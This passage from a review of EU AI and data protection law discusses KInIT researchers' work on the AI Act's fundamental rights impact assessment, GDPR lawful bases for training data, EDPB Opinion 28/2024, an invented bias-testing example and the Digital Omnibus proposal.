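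Mesarčík and colleagues concentrate on the positive side of ethification. In effect, they propose a narrower version of it, in which ethics helps an organisation carry out a duty that a legislature has already imposed. This answers the fear that companies will offer ethics in place of law, but it does not settle who should choose the values or score the risks. In the KInIT method, the developer and its advisers do much of this, and the developer decides which countermeasures to adopt.

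Solarova and colleagues had acknowledged a related worry, "ethics bluewashing", or using ethical language to look responsible without changing much. They replied that ethics could still be crucial where policy had left a vacuum. That reply was stronger in 2022, before the AI Act came into force.

KInIT's project page *Innovatrics* describes workshops on the moral risks of SmartFace, a facial recognition product, and lists the three people who wrote the 2023 article as the project team. Working with a developer gives ethicists a chance to change a product before customers use it, but it also means that KInIT's evidence on facial recognition comes partly from a partner company.

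### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The adopted AI Act contains a third assessment that was not in the Commission's draft. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The private hospital with the talent-spotting tool would probably need a FRIA because healthcare is a public service, but a supermarket chain with the same tool would not.

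The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain its arrangements for human oversight, internal governance and complaints, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. For systems in the areas of Annex III, this general duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. Police who want to use one of the Article 5 exceptions must already complete a FRIA.

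Under Article 27(4), if a DPIA carried out under the GDPR already meets some of these obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. A bank that has assessed the discrimination risks of its credit scoring for a DPIA can reuse that analysis and add what is missing, such as the complaints procedure.

A 2025 study for the European Parliament on how the AI Act interacts with other digital laws nonetheless found that the two assessments create duplication and uncertainty, because they often apply to the same system but differ in scope, supervision and procedure. Article 27(4) can reduce how much the bank has to write, but the bank still answers to a data protection authority for one assessment and a market surveillance authority for the other.

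Other scholars worry more that the FRIA will do too little. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has tried to develop a workable method for the assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a model template, and Mantelero (2025) calls for a more coherent framework while implementation is still under way.

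Mesarčík's papers of 2022 and 2023 analyse the Commission's draft, so they do not cover Article 27. Gavornik and colleagues used the term "fundamental rights impact assessment" for the DPIA, which they described as limited to data protection. KInIT's report on the results of the SensAI project, *Správa o výsledkoch komunikácie, diseminácie a využitia výsledkov projektu* (2026), lists a course that Mesarčík and Podroužek gave at a European summer school in 2025. The lectures included the project's findings on how AI affects fundamental rights.

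The same project produced a full assessment using Mantelero's method, KInIT's *Výskumná správa o posúdení dopadu ALFIE Automl systému na ľudské práva* (2026). It examines ALFIE, a platform that automatically builds machine-learning models from data that users upload. The report names no individual authors, so its conclusions are the institute's rather than Mesarčík's own, although KInIT's *SensAI* page lists him as a member of the project team.

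The method scores the impact on each right by likelihood and severity. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the share of people exposed, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. For data protection, the assessors judged the probability high because the developers confirmed that the platform would process any personal data in an uploaded file, and they had no process to detect it. The assessors judged exposure medium, which made the overall likelihood medium. Severity was high because files might contain health or biometric data, and data is hard to remove from a trained model. Together, these scores made the impact on data protection high. The impact on privacy was also high, while the impacts on human dignity and non-discrimination were medium.

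The assessors concede that the method leaves room for subjectivity, and KInIT helped to build the platform it was assessing. They still found gaps that the project had missed, including the lack of a DPIA for the platform as a whole. They recommend that such platforms check for personal data before training and make their bias tests compulsory. The example also weakens the complaint about duplication, because some of the harm described, such as a model that discriminates against the people it is later used on, can come from design choices made before any deployer has a reason to write a DPIA.

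### The AI Act and digital humanism

Mesarčík returned to the Act's wider values with Natália Slosiarová, a doctoral student at KInIT. Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026), in *Between Principle and Practice*, measure the law against digital humanism, the view that people should shape technology around human needs and values. They take their principles from Erich Prem:

- Technology and humanity develop together.
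- Technology should protect people and the environment.
- It should strengthen democracy and society.
- People can change how technological systems work.
- Humans and machines are fundamentally different.

They find that the AI Act reflects parts of these principles, for example in its attention to fundamental rights, but only partly fulfils the broader vision. They argue that closer alignment would help the Act guide AI in a way that puts people and the well-being of society first.

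The finding is unsurprising, because a law modelled on product safety was always likely to fall short of a philosophical programme. It fits Mantelero's criticism that lawmakers moved away from judging AI by its acceptability to the communities that will live with it, and relied mainly on risk without putting principles specific to AI at the centre. The compulsory ethical assessment requested in 2021 would have given questions about society a place in the conformity procedure. The high-risk category for environmental uses requested that year, which Annex III still lacks, would have directly served Prem's second principle.

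## 2023 to 2026: training data, lawful bases and data quality

The draft AI Act contained almost nothing on generative AI, so the Council and Parliament each later proposed rules for it. Mesarčík, Slosiarová, Podroužek and Bieliková responded to both proposals in *Stance on the regulation of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023). They urged lawmakers to focus on existing risks such as bias, opacity and loss of privacy. They also criticised the definitions, because the Council's wording would have covered translation software, while a phrase like "wide range of applications" left providers room to argue that the rules did not apply to them.

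The authors wanted providers of generative systems and foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) to document where their training data came from and the information that data protection law requires. They also wanted a third party to be able to help audit any model that its provider intended for a high-risk area.

The first request matters because people seldom learn that a developer has used their data. Article 14 GDPR requires a controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the people concerned to inform them, normally within a month, but it waives this duty where informing them would take disproportionate effort. A company cannot write to everyone who has ever posted on a forum, so a record of its sources may be the only way for those people to find out.

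The final AI Act partly follows the paper. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the provenance of their training data for the authorities and to publish a summary of the content used. The Act does not require outside audits of these models, and most providers of high-risk systems check their own products. It also lacks the paper's proposed "know-your-customer" checks, under which providers would make sure that customers used a model as instructed.

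The paper's executive summary does not specify which lawful basis should cover training. Two of Mesarčík's 2024 publications deal with related subjects. *Právo a umelá inteligencia* ("Law and Artificial Intelligence") (Mesarčík, Gyurász and colleagues, 2024) is a textbook with seven authors. The university's catalogue does not show who wrote which chapter, so any passage it contains on lawful bases cannot be attributed to Mesarčík personally without further evidence. *General Data Protection Regulation* (Mesarčík and Hamuľák, 2024) reviews the GDPR's principles, individual rights and enforcement. Its abstract outlines a discussion of how the GDPR can adapt to AI, and amendments to make enforcement more uniform across member states, but contains no position on lawful bases for training.

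### Finding a lawful basis

Consent rarely works for data scraped from the web. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove it. Developers of large language models scrape nearly the whole internet, according to *Generative AI and data protection* (2025), so they have no contact with most of the people whose data they collect. Somebody who posted on a gardening forum in 2012 was not agreeing to AI training. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and a developer cannot easily remove one person's posts from a trained model.

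Developers cannot use the contract basis to process data about people who have never dealt with them, so they usually rely on Article 6(1)(f). It allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override that interest.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how this basis applies to AI models, because national authorities had no common position. The Board answered that December in Opinion 28/2024, whose Slovak version is the EDPB's *Stanovisko 28/2024 k určitým aspektom ochrany údajov* (2024). A controller that relies on legitimate interest must pass three steps:

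1. It must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. If the developer could achieve the same result in a less intrusive way, for example with less personal data, it fails this step.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

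The last step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Authorities can consider whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether people know that their data are online. A developer that would otherwise fail this step can add measures to reduce the impact, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count.

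A company that trains on its own customers' data faces a different difficulty, because it collected the data for another purpose. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) gives the example of a shop that collects addresses for deliveries and later uses them to train a recommendation system. The shop must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one under Article 6(4). Funta and Kohlenz, both at Danubius University in Slovakia, argue that training, validation and use can each involve a change of purpose. They also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose, since it does not allow customers to foresee what will happen to their data.

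### When a model contains personal data

A language model can reproduce parts of its training documents, including a person's name and address, even though it consists of numbers and does not store the documents as files. The EDPB therefore concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is negligible that anyone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain them through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. National authorities assess each model separately, using the developer's documentation, and take into account all the means that the controller or somebody else is reasonably likely to use.

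The answer affects what happens after unlawful training:

| Situation | The EDPB's position |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and its developer goes on to use it | The effect depends on the case, including whether training and use serve separate purposes |
| The model contains personal data and another controller deploys it | The deployer should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, looking at the source of the data and any ruling by an authority or court |
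| The developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it | The unlawful training should not affect later use, although the GDPR still covers any new personal data processed with the model |

A deployer can check the source of the data only if the developer has recorded it, which strengthens the case for the request Mesarčík and colleagues made fourteen months earlier. The position on anonymised models is more questionable because it gives developers less reason to comply at the start, although an authority can still penalise them for the original training.

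Special-category data also need an exception under Article 9, because a lawful basis under Article 6 does not lift the ban on processing them. Explicit consent is impractical for the same reasons as ordinary consent. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves does not cover a post that mentions a friend's illness. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Applied strictly, the ruling would make large-scale scraping very hard to defend.

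### Representative data and data minimisation

Article 10 of the AI Act seems to require more data, while the GDPR requires less. Providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for and take steps to correct biases likely to affect people's rights or lead to discrimination.

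Data minimisation conflicts less than it first appears with collecting more data to correct bias, because which data are necessary depends on the purpose. A hiring model that works for only one ethnic group does not achieve its purpose, so if more data from a minority would correct that, the controller can argue that they are necessary. But a developer often cannot tell how much data it needs until it has trained the model, and Article 9's ban on using sensitive data applies even when the data would be useful.

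The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data against bias, originally Article 10(5) and now Article 4a, addresses the GDPR's ban on processing such data. A recital in the 2024 Act describes this processing as a matter of substantial public interest, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9 GDPR. The 2024 text also required strict control over access and a record of why the processing was necessary. Mesarčík and colleagues had listed bias among the existing risks that lawmakers should address, but they take no position in their summary on using sensitive data to detect it.

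### A hiring model tested for ethnic bias

This example is invented and does not come from Mesarčík's work. A warehouse company in Košice buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. Staff suspect that it disadvantages Roma applicants, but the application form does not ask about ethnicity.

The company first tries a test without sensitive data. It submits pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the tool treats both applications in each pair alike. The tool could still be biased, because it also uses postcodes, and many Roma in the area live in separate settlements. The company records why synthetic data are inadequate, and relies on its legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination as its lawful basis. It then invites past applicants to state their ethnicity in a voluntary survey kept apart from their applications. Of those who reply, 480 belong to the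 majority and 120 are Roma.

| | Majority applicants shortlisted | Roma applicants shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With postcodes | 192 of 480 (40%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 15 points |
| Without postcodes | 186 of 480 (38.75%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 3.75 points |

The original gap is about three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 60 replies and similar percentages, the gap would be smaller than one standard error, and the company could conclude very little. Data minimisation therefore does not require the company to stop at 60 people, because a survey that small would collect sensitive data without answering the question.

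After the company removes postcodes, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance, but this does not prove equal treatment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of Roma applicants to about 13 points against them, and the people who answered the survey may differ from those who did not.

The example shows why lawmakers extended the permission. Under the 2024 text, only the provider could use it, but it was the employer who had contact with the applicants. The main argument against the extension is that many more organisations, including employers with weak security, can now hold lists of people's ethnicity or health conditions. The duty to delete the data limits this risk, but the company must then run a new survey to repeat the test after the next update.

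### Health data

In *Healthcare Innovation and Artificial Intelligence in European Union* (2024), Shebanova, Mesarčík and Slosiarová considered how the AI Act fits with the EU's rules on medical devices and with the European Health Data Space, a law on sharing health records that was then close to adoption. Their summary contains little about when companies may reuse patient data. In it, they welcome guidance on how developers of medical AI should apply the data governance rules of the health data space, and propose that the Commission recognise local associations to help introduce it.

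The law, adopted in 2025, lets developers apply for permits to train and test algorithms on health records in a secure environment. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and patients will be able to opt out. The summary does not cover whether an opt-out is enough.

Its most original proposal concerns medical systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Shebanova and colleagues suggest an "anticipatory" assessment of the learning algorithm and the provider's data governance, instead of repeated assessments as the system changes. The AI Act already has a narrower rule that requires no new assessment for changes the provider planned and documented at the initial one. The proposal would save small companies money, but it relies heavily on the quality of the incoming data. A system could follow an approved procedure and still become less accurate if a hospital began to treat a different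 group of patients.

### The Omnibus proposal on AI training

The unfinished half of the Digital Omnibus would add a provision on AI training to the GDPR. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, an opinion piece from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that companies would have to apply enhanced safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object.

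The member states changed their minds about this during 2026. The EU's two data protection bodies had accepted the idea in February, provided that it came with safeguards, but in April Agence Europe (2026) reported that a Council draft explicitly rejected the article. The position that the Council adopted in October restored it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out the main points:

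- Companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest.
- The right to object under Article 21 GDPR, along with safeguards, would apply to all such processing, whatever its lawful basis.
- Special-category data could remain in training data only incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.
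- A separate Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as not personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. This could make it easier to buy training data.

Supporters want legal certainty. EAIF (2026), an industry group, argues that unclear legal bases for AI development burden European start-ups out of proportion to the risks. Companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, as Cornelißen notes, but its use has been legally contested.

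The privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the text would automatically treat a company's interest as overriding, even for people who have never been its customers and for posts that are decades old. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns more cautiously in *The Digital Omnibus* of a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. By contrast, Cornelißen expects the balancing test to survive because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

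If courts still required companies to pass the full balancing test, the article would add little to Opinion 28/2024. But if they read it as a presumption, people would have to show why their interests should prevail over a company's, often without knowing that the company had used their data. The safeguards do not remove this concern. noyb points out that the duties the Council mentions already apply under the GDPR, and the EDPB does not count existing duties as extra protection in the balancing test. The right to object in Article 21 is also weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed, since a controller can generally refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds.

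The rule on special-category data would change the law more clearly. Under *Meta Platforms*, a single sensitive item can make a bulk collection unlawful, whereas the Council of the EU would tolerate such items if the company had not sought them. In comments the Council circulated in March, Latvia objected to an exception for AI alone, arguing that the GDPR should remain technology-neutral. A research team using ordinary statistics on the same data would indeed gain nothing from the exception.

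The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. EAIF expects clearer rules to help European start-ups, while noyb expects the largest gains to go to American companies that have collected personal data for decades. Both could be right, because a small firm may save on legal advice and still fall further behind a competitor with far more data.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Germany's reported objections included the lack of an impact assessment and weak protection for trade secrets, so it may have opposed the package for reasons unrelated to AI training. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden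 über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.
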